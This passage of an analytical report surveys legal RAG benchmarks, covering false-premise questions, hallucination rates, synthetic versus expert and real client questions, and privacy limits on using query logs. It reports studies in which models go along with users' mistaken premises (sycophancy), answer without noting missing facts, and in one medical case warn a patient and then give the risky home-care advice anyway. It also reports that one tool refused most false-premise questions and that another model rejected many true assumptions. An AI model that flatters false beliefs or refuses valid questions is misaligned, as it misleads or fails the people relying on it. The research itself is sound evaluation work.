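| 25% | 65.0 | 77.8 |

A wins narrowly with ClaimRAG-LAW's mix and loses badly with the other two. The lead changes hands at a share of 4.8 percent.

Reweighting also magnifies the noise. With 13 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 27 points. That adds 1.1 points of uncertainty to the total when the category counts for 4.1 percent of it, 3.5 points at 13 percent, and 6.8 points at 25 percent.

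A useful estimate needs far more questions. A margin of error of m requires about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² questions. In the worst case, when p is one half, that is 96 questions for a margin of ten points and 384 for a margin of five. To show that a system fails less than 5 percent of the time, a builder would need 72 questions with no failures. At ClaimRAG-LAW's rate of 13 in 317, the builder would need to generate about 2,300 questions to get 96 with false premises, so it makes more sense to write false-premise questions on purpose.

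### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Das and colleagues took their question categories from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues; preprint 2024, journal version 2025), a study led by researchers at Stanford. The Stanford-led team put 202 questions to three commercial research tools for American lawyers and to GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so nobody could choose them based on how the tools performed.

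Twenty-two questions, or 10.9 percent, had false premises. For ten of them, the researchers drew court decisions at random from CourtListener, an online archive, and kept those for which a judge had briefly summarised the holding, the point of law the court decided. They then reversed each holding and asked for a case supporting the reversed version. One of these questions asks for a Colorado case holding that people who represent themselves can be awarded attorney's fees. Another ten ask for a case supporting an absurd rule, such as one under which a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight headed for someone's solar panels. The last two ask about the career of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

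In the spring of 2024, Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the 202 questions accurately, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 percent and Ask Practical Law AI about 20 percent. Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, which is surprising because they were meant to expose a weakness. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the false premise, while Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions. Magesh and colleagues attributed no more than 6 percent of any commercial tool's hallucinations to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user.

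Two features of the test probably made this category easier. In this category alone, a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. Also, 20 of the 22 questions state a legal claim and ask for a case to support it, so a tool can succeed by searching for one and finding none. The question about Justice Ginsburg is different because it asks why she dissented and assumes that she did. Before building the benchmark, the researchers tried that false premise on Ask Practical Law AI, which failed to correct it and added more false information about the case. Because of that timing, the trial isn't counted in the results.

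Even a perfect score on 22 questions would leave room for a true failure rate of up to 15 percent.

### Newer legal tests

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested the Westlaw and Lexis tools again, but on the different task of surveying statutes across the American states. The newer results on false premises cover general-purpose models and other bodies of law.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Islamic law without giving them documents to search. Six accepted misleading assumptions more than 40 percent of the time, and the worst did so 86 percent of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt, a common way to improve answers, raised the acceptance rate by about 3.5 points. Models that accepted more false premises also did worse on the benchmark overall, with a correlation of −0.87. This suggests that a good part of the problem is missing knowledge,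 since a model can't correct a mistake about a rule it hasn't learned. A RAG system may do better if its retriever finds the rule.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) covers the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's data-protection law, with nine false-premise questions on each. Its method is mostly to attach one article's subject to another article's number, as in "Does Article 20 of the GDPR govern breach notification to the supervisory authority?" This tests whether a model agrees too readily, but the user is openly asking whether the claim is true. A subtler question is which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline. No article does, because the law leaves such deadlines to separate regulations. Someone who knew about the deadline but had never read the law could easily make that mistake.

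### How common false premises are in real questions

In the best-known count, 2,202 of 8,466 Reddit questions (26 percent) had a false premise. Yu and colleagues collected the questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had annotators compare each one with its most popular reply. A question counted as having a false premise if the reply contradicted something the asker had assumed. For example, one person assumed that water must reach 100 degrees to become steam, and asked why saunas don't cause serious burns.

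That share depends heavily on how false-premise questions are defined. Yu and colleagues cite another team that counted only 10 percent on the same forum, because it left out questions whose premise the reply rejected only in part. The forum also attracts people who are confused about something, and Yu and colleagues kept only questions and replies with many votes.

Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and found false premises in about 13. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 21 percent.

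*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) started from 33,090 medical questions that patients had posted on Reddit, each with a reply from a verified clinician. GPT-5 summarised the question the patient had asked and the question the clinician had in effect answered. Where the two differed, it listed the misconceptions the clinician had corrected. After further filtering, 1,103 questions remained, or 3.3 percent.

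This was a way to collect examples, and it underestimates how common they are. A physician checked 60 of the questions that GPT-5 had not flagged and found one that it should have flagged. Sambara and colleagues describe this as a false negative rate of under 2 percent, but one in 60 of the roughly 32,000 remaining questions would be about 530 missed cases, or a third of all such cases. Including them would raise the share to about 5 percent. With only 60 checked, the real number of misses could be several times higher or close to zero. Clinicians also don't correct every mistake they notice.

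| Questions | Share with a false premise | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit explanations (Yu and colleagues) | 26% | Includes partly false premises |
| Same forum, stricter count | 10% | Leaves out partly false premises |
| Natural Questions | under 5% | Heavy filtering |
| Chatbot conversations (Wang and colleagues) | about 13% | Only 100 questions |
| Patients' questions (Sambara and colleagues) | at least 3.3% | Counts only corrections that clinicians made |

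Nobody seems to have published the share of legal questions that contain a false premise. Wang and colleagues expect that it may be higher in law and medicine than in ordinary chatbot use, because the public knows less about both, and they call for separate estimates. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often describe their claims in terms of popular misconceptions, and says a model will probably build its answer on those misconceptions. Neither work measured how often this happens. Magesh and colleagues note that only the companies selling legal research tools know what their users ask.

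ClaimRAG-LAW's 4.1 percent share of false-premise questions could be too low, but there is no figure for real legal enquiries to compare it with. A legal advice service could produce one with fairly little work. If a lawyer labelled 400 randomly chosen enquiries and found false premises in 13 percent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

### Writing false premises on purpose

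The simplest method starts from a triple, a fact split into a subject, a relation and an object. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) describes how two earlier projects took triples from Wikipedia data, replaced the object with a similar but wrong one, and put the result into a question template. For the invented rule, "ordinary deadline, is, one month" could become "ordinary deadline, is, six weeks", which gives "Why does a company have six weeks to answer an ordinary request?" The original triple already contains the correction. The method suits numbers, dates and article references, but a legal condition with an "unless" in it doesn't fit neatly into three parts.

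A benchmark builder can also invent the subject of a question, as the Stanford team did with Judge Wilgarten. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a program filled question templates with made-up animals, medicines and countries to produce 2,078 questions, then filled the same templates with real ones to produce another 2,072.

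ELOQ produces questions that sound as if a document should answer them when it doesn't. It works in five steps:

1. A model lists the claims in a news article.
2. A program hides a third of the claims, and the model, which can no longer see the article, guesses what they were. The program repeats this with the other thirds, for several rounds.
3. The model deletes any guess that the article supports.
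4. It writes a question about each remaining guess.
5. It removes any question that the article answers after all.

The last step reverses the usual answerability filter, keeping the questions that the filter would normally discard. In a check of 216 questions, about half of them ordinary questions included for comparison, the method's labels matched the final human verdict 95 percent of the time.

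Peng and colleagues call these questions out-of-scope and distinguish them from false-premise questions. The difference matters in law. Suppose the model writes the question "What must a company include in the registered letter it has to send to announce an extension?" The passage about deadlines doesn't mention a letter. If another article requires one, the premise is true and the retriever has found the wrong passage. If no law requires one, the assistant should tell the user so. A lawyer has to decide which reference answer is right, because the passage alone doesn't show whether a letter is required.

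Each false premise in a benchmark needs a true counterpart, because a system that rejects every premise would get a perfect score on a test with only false ones. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) is a set of synthetic patient questions that experts verified. When it appeared, no leading model corrected more than 30 percent of its false premises. Wang and colleagues gave models isolated assumptions to check, some of them from *Cancer-Myth*. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 of 100 false assumptions, but it also rejected 80 of 116 true ones. That is 63.5 percent correct on an even mix of true and false assumptions, and 39.5 percent if a realistic 13 percent are false.

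In complete answers, too, methods that made models better at correcting false premises usually made them worse on ordinary questions. When 13 percent of the questions had false premises, just asking the model the question worked best. A legal assistant also does harm if it tells a tenant with a valid claim that she has misunderstood the law.

### DLawBench: what the client believes and what the court found

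*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes mistaken beliefs from real disputes. It uses 461 court opinions, 264 from China and 197 from US federal courts, that set out both the parties' claims and the court's findings. Twenty-five legal experts turned the cases into 5,532 pairs of statements, about 12 per case. One statement gives the client's belief in everyday language, and the other gives the court's version. In 3,800 pairs, the two are in dispute.

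A language model plays the client and is given only the client's beliefs. The model being tested plays the lawyer, asks questions for up to ten turns and writes a legal memo. A panel of three judge models then compares the conversation and memo with both versions of the facts. The experts made sure a careful lawyer could discover or infer the problem with each disputed belief from facts the client knows.

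The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.837 for covering the facts but only 0.583 for handling them correctly in the memo. In one dispute over a bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for coverage and 0.10 for handling. It asked sensible questions and invented nothing, but it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus. Models also did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or said little than with cooperative ones, while clients who argued back caused less trouble.

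The 69 percent of disputed pairs is not an estimate of how often clients are wrong, because Zhang and colleagues selected cases that had gone to court and had detailed findings, and a disputed belief may be true but hard to prove. Lawyers probably also shaped many of the parties' claims, and may have removed the crudest misunderstandings before the court wrote its opinion. Annotators recognised the simulated clients' intended manner 97 percent of the time, but that didn't test whether ordinary clients hold such beliefs.

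### Do planted errors resemble people's mistakes?

Yu and colleagues chose real questions because they expected hand-written false premises to be very different from real ones, though they didn't test this. Their examples partly support them. In a sample of 50 false-premise questions, 44 percent contained a wrong assumption that something had a certain property or that one fact explained another. Such assumptions are often implicit. Someone who asks how martial artists punch through cement blocks without breaking a hand assumes the blocks are strong without saying so. Replacing the object of a triple produces a cruder mistake, a single wrong fact that is stated explicitly.

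Patients' mistakes can be even harder to isolate. In an example from Sambara and colleagues, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how best to remove a splinter. Every fact she gives may be true, but she wrongly assumes that she should treat the toe at home, when a diabetic with those symptoms needs a doctor. GPT-5 warned her about this and then explained how to treat it at home anyway. Sambara and colleagues argue that doing well on synthetic errors is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

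The gym member makes the same kind of mistake. The two extra months exist, and the member has missed only the condition. A triple would more likely yield a question that wrongly assumes a six-week deadline, which an assistant can correct by looking up one number. To correct the member, the assistant has to notice that "week six" matters, although the member mentions it only in passing.

Still, there is good evidence that synthetic questions with planted errors can reveal a general weakness. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off between correcting false premises and accepting true ones on two sets of real questions and two synthetic sets. This doesn't show that synthetic questions would rank legal assistants correctly, and none of these studies ranked the same systems on both planted and natural legal mistakes.

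A benchmark builder without access to users' questions could ask advisers at a legal help desk which misunderstandings they correct most often. A model could then write several questions containing each misunderstanding, along with a version in which the client has the law right, such as one where a gym announces its extension in week three. A lawyer would need to check both versions, because a change of three weeks reverses the correct answer.

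## From synthetic legal questions to those of experts and clients

GPT-4 wrote all 317 questions in ClaimRAG-LAW, so nobody could tell whether its results would hold for questions from people. In August 2026 the same three researchers published a follow-up, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, for which an outside legal expert wrote another 142 questions about the same two laws. They conclude that the patterns they found generalise to the expert's questions. The broad gap between the GPT models and Llama does, but the error rates and the order of the systems changed a good deal.

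Like an AI model, an expert who writes test questions has no legal problem to solve. *NitiBench* (Akarajaradwong, Pothavorn and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on lawyers' questions and on real inquiries to Thailand's tax authority. Answers to the real inquiries scored little more than half as high as answers to the lawyers' questions.

### Counting hallucinations by claim and by answer

ClaimRAG-LAW first reanalysed the answers to the synthetic questions from the original eight systems, each of which paired a retriever (BM25 or E5) with an answering model. A claim counts as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't support it. The claim-level hallucination rate is the average share of hallucinated claims in an answer, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one.

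The answer-level hallucination rate ranged from 8.3 percent, for BM25 with GPT-5 on Luxembourg's civil code, to 48.3 percent, for E5 with Llama on the GDPR. Claim-level rates were lower, from 1.2 to 17.9 percent. By the published counts, 61 percent of the answers with hallucinations contained only one hallucinated claim, though one answer from E5 with GPT-5 contained nine.

Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If each of n claims has the same independent chance c of being a hallucination, then

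answer-level rate = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

On the GDPR, GPT-4 was about equally accurate with either retriever, with a claim-level rate of about 3 percent, but it made 13.5 claims per answer with BM25 and 6.9 with E5. From these figures, the formula gives answer-level rates of 33 percent with BM25 and 19 percent with E5. The reported rates were 30.9 and 20.1 percent.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* also reports strict rates, which include only contradicted claims. By definition these can't exceed the ordinary rates, yet they do in 10 of the 28 answer-level results across both sets of questions. For example, BM25 with GPT-5 has an ordinary rate of 8.3 percent on the civil code and a strict rate of 16.6 percent. The two rates are probably based on different evidence. A claim that a retrieved chunk supports seems to be left out of the ordinary rate, but it may still be included in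 the strict rate if it contradicts the reference answer. The claim checker was also very poor at recognising contradictions in the team's earlier test. The finding that GPT-5 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4 therefore deserves little weight.

### Results by category and persona

The researchers describe false-premise questions as particularly prone to hallucination. In the synthetic set, this held only for the civil code, where six of the eight systems did worse on these questions than on general research questions. On the GDPR, six of the eight did better. The set has only 13 false-premise questions, so both results could be chance. BM25 with GPT-5 gave no faulty answers to the 13, while BM25 with Mixtral gave faulty answers to all five about the civil code.

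The systems also differed sharply on factual questions about the civil code. With BM25, Llama and Mixtral each answered 75 percent of the 24 questions faultily, while GPT-5 gave no faulty answers. With E5, Llama's rate fell to 25 percent and Mixtral's to zero. In the original results, BM25 had somehow supplied Llama and Mixtral with worse French passages than the GPT models, and the same problem may have occurred here.

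*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* also concludes that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging, but its figures mostly contradict this. Questions labelled as a citizen's had a lower answer-level rate than those labelled as a legal expert's in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law. Three of the four exceptions involve BM25 on the civil code, and the largest is Llama's, at 80 percent for citizen questions and 26.2 percent for expert ones. The labels are only a lawyer's judgment of who might ask each question.

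### The outside expert's 142 questions

One legal expert from outside the team wrote 71 questions on each law. The team ran six systems on them, leaving out the two with Mixtral. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination.

| System | GDPR, synthetic | GDPR, expert-written | Civil code, synthetic | Civil code, expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 29.5 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 40.8 |
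| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3 | 25.4 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 25.4 |

On the GDPR, the six systems' average answer-level rate fell from 31 percent on the synthetic questions to 22 percent on the expert's, but their average claim-level rate rose from 4.5 to 8.2 percent. Both could happen because the answers to the expert's questions were less than half as long, with an average of 5.1 claims instead of 11.3. A larger share of the systems' claims was unsupported on the expert's questions, but a builder who looked only at the answer-level rate would think those questions were easier.

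The order of the systems carried over only in part. Kendall's tau between the synthetic and expert-written rankings is about 0.2 for the GDPR and 0.55 for the civil code. With 71 questions per law, a rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about nine points, so some of the swaps are probably noise. On the civil code, five of the six systems kept the same order relative to one another, but BM25 with GPT-5 dropped from first to joint fourth, a change too large to be noise. A builder who relied on the synthetic civil code questions would have chosen BM25 with GPT-5, which gave faulty answers to a third of the expert's questions, while E5 with GPT-4 did so for fewer than one in ten.

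BM25 with GPT-5 did worse on the civil code in every category, including general research (10.2 to 30.8 percent), so the different mix of questions can't explain its fall. The retriever can't fully explain it either, because BM25 with GPT-4 improved. GPT-5 may have done worse because it adds material of its own when the passages don't fully answer a question. It made 4.9 claims per answer to these questions, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4.

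The expert's questions also give some evidence on whether GPT-4 gained from writing the original test. On the synthetic questions, GPT-5 had the lower answer-level hallucination rate with BM25, and GPT-4 had the lower rate with E5. On the expert's questions, GPT-4 had the lower rate in all four comparisons. If writing the questions had given GPT-4 a large advantage, it should have done worse relative to GPT-5 when somebody else wrote them. But short answers make a low hallucination rate easier to achieve, and the paper doesn't state who wrote the reference answers to the new questions.

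### False premises in the expert's questions

The published percentages by category fit a set of 58 general research questions, 57 questions with false premises, 19 factual questions and 8 others. Questions with false premises therefore make up 40 percent of the expert's set, compared with 4.1 percent of GPT-4's. Neither share estimates how often users are mistaken. The next table combines the two laws and counts the answers with at least one hallucination.

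| System | Synthetic false premises (13) | Expert-written false premises (57) | Expert-written general research (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 5 | 27 (47%) | 19 (33%) |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 4 | 9 (16%) | 10 (17%) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 0 | 18 (32%) | 13 (22%) |
| E5 + Llama | 8 | 25 (44%) | 14 (24%) |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3 | 5 (9%) | 2 (3%) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 2 | 18 (32%) | 9 (16%) |

Five of the six systems did worse on the expert's false-premise questions than on the expert's general ones. This is much stronger evidence for the researchers' view that false premises are hard than the 13 synthetic questions could provide. It also shows that the perfect score of BM25 with GPT-5 on those 13 was weak evidence that it handles false premises well. If the two sets were equally hard for that system, a split as uneven as 0 failures in 13 questions and 18 in 57 would occur about one time in 75. This was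 the most striking of six comparisons, so the difference could still be due to chance, but the expert may well have written subtler false premises than GPT-4 did.

The hallucination rate is an awkward measure for these questions because it doesn't record whether the system corrected the premise. Take the gym member who believes that an extension announced in week six is valid. A system could reply that a complex request allows two further months, for a total of three. The passage supports both claims, so the answer contains no hallucination, but the advice is wrong. An answer that corrected the member but added one unsupported remark about filing a complaint would count as faulty.

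The documents, the six systems, the scoring method and the research team stayed the same, so the comparison tests the effect of changing who writes the questions. It can't reveal a problem common to both sets, such as a claim checker that rejects correct statements in unfamiliar wording.

### Lawyers' questions and taxpayers' inquiries

Questions written by people can be as artificial as those written by models. For the larger part of NitiBench, Akarajaradwong and colleagues recruited law students, recent graduates and law-firm staff, gave them one section of a Thai financial law at a time, and paid them about $0.89 for each question and answer. Other legal experts reviewed the results. The team admits that the 3,730 questions "lack naturalness" and are not worded as ordinary users would word them.

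The procedure seems to be at fault, because a question-writing model normally gets the same task. In *Leveraging LLMs to Build a Semi-Synthetic Dataset for Legal Information Retrieval*, Proietti, Passaro and Lenci had GPT-4o write 8,076 questions about the Italian Civil Code and check the results for less than $30 in total. They told it to ask only about the content of one article. Human reviewers then judged only whether the article contained the answer.

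Writing from a single section also makes questions ambiguous, because the writer doesn't see similar rules elsewhere. One question in NitiBench is how many days a taxpayer has to pay after receiving a tax assessment notice. The reference answer is seven, from a section on assessments made early to protect tax collection. Another section of the same code allows 30 days, and so does a law on petroleum tax. A system that answers 30 loses marks, although many taxpayers would probably need that answer.

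The smaller part of NitiBench consists of 50 inquiries that Thailand's Revenue Department had received since 2021. The reference answers are the department's replies, shortened by GPT-4o mini. In one inquiry, an animal hospital asks whether it can charge value-added tax on treatment but not on medicine, and whether the tax applies to disinfectants and supplies such as cotton and needles. Answering an inquiry requires three sections of law on average, compared with one for each of the lawyers' questions. The table shows the percentage of relevant sections that each of eight retrievers placed among its first ten results.

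| Retriever | Lawyers' questions | Real inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, trained further with human labels | 93.8 | 49.9 |
| BGE-M3, trained further with automatic labels | 93.4 | 48.3 |
| BGE-M3 | 91.9 | 55.5 |
| Cohere | 91.2 | 41.4 |
| Jina ColBERT v2 | 88.9 | 14.7 |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 87.5 | 54.9 |
| NV-Embed v1 | 77.6 | 9.7 |
| BM25 | 71.5 | 32.0 |

Kendall's tau between the two columns is 0.43. BM25, the worst retriever on the lawyers' questions, beat two of the others on the real inquiries. The top two had received extra training on questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the laws. The extra training helped slightly on the lawyers' questions and may have hurt on the real ones, though a six-point difference on 50 inquiries could be chance.

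The subject matter doesn't explain the gap. Most of the inquiries concern the Revenue Code, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues also report that, for that code alone, 91 percent of relevant sections were found for the lawyers' questions and 50 percent for the inquiries.

Five answering models, all now superseded, lost a similar amount. On a 100-point score for how fully an answer covers the reference answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 89.7 on the lawyers' questions to 51.0 on the inquiries, and the share of its answers that contradicted the reference rose from 4 to 44 percent. Better retrieval would hardly have helped, since Claude's scores were 93.4 and 52.0 when the team gave it exactly the right sections.

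Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped places in the models' ranking, for a tau of 0.8. But the ranking on the inquiries was unstable. Typhoon 2 70B, a model adapted to Thai, rose from fourth place to first when the models also received sections that the retrieved ones referred to. Fifty inquiries are enough to show that scores fall sharply on such cases, but too few to choose between similar models.

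The inquiries are also harder for reasons other than being real. People write to a tax authority when the law is unclear to them, and a reply can depend on several provisions. The inquiries also differ from typical lay questions. For example, a textile company asking about its directors' foreign fees cites the relevant section and paragraph of the code.

### What a client's message contains

A lay person's message about the data-protection rule can differ from a synthetic question, as an invented pair shows. The synthetic question is "How long may a company take to answer a complex request for a copy of personal data?" The client writes, "I quit my gym in January because of how the manager treated me and they STILL take money every month. Asked for everything they have on me ages ago and all I got was an email saying it's complicated. I'm so fed up. Can they just ignore me?"

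| | Synthetic question | Client's message | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Needs none | Gives no date for the request or the email | Ask for both dates and the email's wording |
| Vocabulary | "a copy of personal data" | "everything they have on me" | Recognise a request under data-protection law |
| Issues | One deadline | The deadline, the payments and perhaps the manager's conduct | Separate them |
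| Jurisdiction | Follows from the source passage | Not stated | Ask, or state which law it assumes |
| Emotion | None | Anger about the whole dispute | Find out whether the manager's conduct matters legally |

The deadline depends on the email. If the email arrived within a month of the request and announced an extension, the gym has three months in total. If it came later, or said only that the request was complicated, the gym had one month. "Three months", the correct answer to the synthetic question, could therefore be wrong for this client.

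In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many important facts people leave out when they describe a dispute. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read the claims and facts of Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts considered essential to the dispute, and the others included 68.1 percent, in messages of similar length. Legal training evidently helps people pick out what matters. The percentages may not apply to real clients, who remember their own dispute better than a case they read for two minutes but may also want to hide something.

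As an example of lay vocabulary, *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes people who say they were "defrauded" when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. In some of these cases the offence is illegal fundraising, and an assistant that searches for the client's word finds the wrong law.

Like questions that don't state their jurisdiction, the Thai inquiries leave out context that would help a retriever. People who write to the Revenue Department don't need to say that they are asking about the Revenue Code, but the retriever's input doesn't show where the inquiry was sent. The relevant sections came from four laws, but the retriever also returned irrelevant ones from about twenty others.

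### Simulated consultations

LexPilot and PLawBench both add such features on purpose, and DLawBench similarly gives a simulated client mistaken beliefs drawn from court cases. PLawBench's experts wrote 60 public consultations from case material, adding vagueness and emotional passages and leaving out facts. The answering model has to ask the client questions, and it earns marks for bringing out facts that would change the legal result. In another 750 questions, the model analyzes cases whose facts are fairly clear.

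The two tasks ranked 24 models, most from 2025, quite differently. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in case analysis and ninth in consultations, while GPT-5 came twelfth in case analysis and second in consultations. Ernie 5.0 ranked near the middle for case analysis and last for consultations. A test that sets out the facts neatly would therefore be a poor way to choose an assistant for the public. Shi and colleagues' overall scores don't separate the effects of emotion, vagueness and missing facts, so we can't tell which caused the models the most difficulty.

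LexPilot isolates the effect of missing facts. It has two versions of a consultation for each of 432 Chinese judgments, one with all the essential details and one without those that decide the dispute. Two legal experts wrote sample dialogues, a language model wrote the rest in the same manner, and the experts corrected them. Ten models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. The score measures agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Mistaking a dismissal for full support lowers the score more than mistaking it for partial support.

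The average score was 0.51 with complete consultations and 0.35 with incomplete ones. Letting the models question a simulated client for up to three rounds raised the lower average only to 0.39. Claude Opus 5 did best in all three conditions, with 0.65, 0.43 and 0.52 respectively. Missing facts alone lowered the scores but barely changed the ranking of the ten models, with a tau of 0.82 between complete and incomplete consultations. The ranking changed more in PLawBench, probably because it rewards a different skill, asking good questions.

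In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues also tested how three models reply without being told to ask questions. The models told the client in only 4 to 7 percent of cases that essential information was missing, and predicted the verdict anyway in 34 to 41 percent. A benchmark of complete questions can't detect this behavior, because a direct answer is always the right response to a complete question.

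These consultations are still synthetic, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The missing facts are always decisive to the case, the simulated client answers cooperatively in the main experiment, and the client doesn't bring up an unrelated problem halfway through.

### Cleaning up questions from a law firm

Real consultations can also become benchmark questions, but they usually change in the process. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents LegalHalBench, a set of 1,988 questions on Chinese law. Most of the civil questions came from telephone consultations and online enquiries at a law firm. A program assembled the criminal questions from passages in court judgments.

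The team removed questions shorter than 20 words and rephrased unclear ones so that they had an answer. Both steps make scoring easier but remove things that make clients' questions difficult. Applied to English, the length rule would exclude "asked my old gym for my data 5 weeks ago, nothing back", which has 12 words. Rephrasing would turn "all I got was an email saying it's complicated" into a statement about whether the gym had announced an extension, which the assistant should have asked about.

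LegalHalBench therefore provides better evidence about the subjects clients raise than about how they raise them. Even the subjects are partly the team's choice, because it selected areas of law that earlier statistics had shown to be common, such as inheritance, traffic accidents and lending. A benchmark builder with access to similar records could keep each original message beside the edited one and test systems on both. The difference in scores would show how much the editing had helped the systems.

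### Why logs of real queries are not enough

Privacy is the first obstacle to using such records. A message about a dispute with the manager of a small town's only gym can identify the sender even if it gives no name. The LexPilot team masked sensitive details, replaced names and had experts check every dialogue. It also decided to publish case numbers instead of the text of the judgments, which are already on a public website.

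In many legal systems, messages to a lawyer are also privileged, which means that a court can't normally force the client or the lawyer to reveal them. Sharing them with outsiders can forfeit that protection, so a law firm may have to refuse even a careful research team unless its clients agree, and the clients who agree may not be typical.

Logs of real questions also leave out people who never asked. People who call a law firm already recognise that their problem is legal and may expect to pay. Those who write to a tax authority include companies with accountants. A public chatbot would attract other people, perhaps with smaller problems or less idea of what the law covers. So even real questions from one service can't show how well an assistant would do at another.

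Real questions also cover the law unevenly. To train their own model, Hu and colleagues started with 12,149 questions from a public collection based on real situations, but found that these left many legal provisions uncovered, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write 3,883 more from the text of the law. Benchmark builders who need to test rare but serious matters have the same reason to add synthetic questions.

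Finally, a log seldom contains answers good enough to grade against. Hu and colleagues found that the answers in the public collection were uninformative and didn't cite the relevant law. GPT-4 Turbo wrote replacements but sometimes invented statutes, so the team looked up the closest real ones and had the model revise its answers. For LegalHalBench, a language model again drafted the reference answers, and legal experts corrected them. The team then tested several models on the benchmark, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the experiment with seven models, wrong reference answers were the main source of self-bias. A test made of clients' questions can have the same problem if a model writes the reference answers.

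Answers also go out of date when the law changes, which is why NitiBench uses only inquiries from 2021 onwards. The correct answer to a message like the gym client's depends on the dates, which a log of opening messages doesn't include. Such a log therefore can't show whether an assistant would have given better advice if it had asked for them. LexPilot can test this because the court's judgment supplies the facts that its simulated clients leave out.
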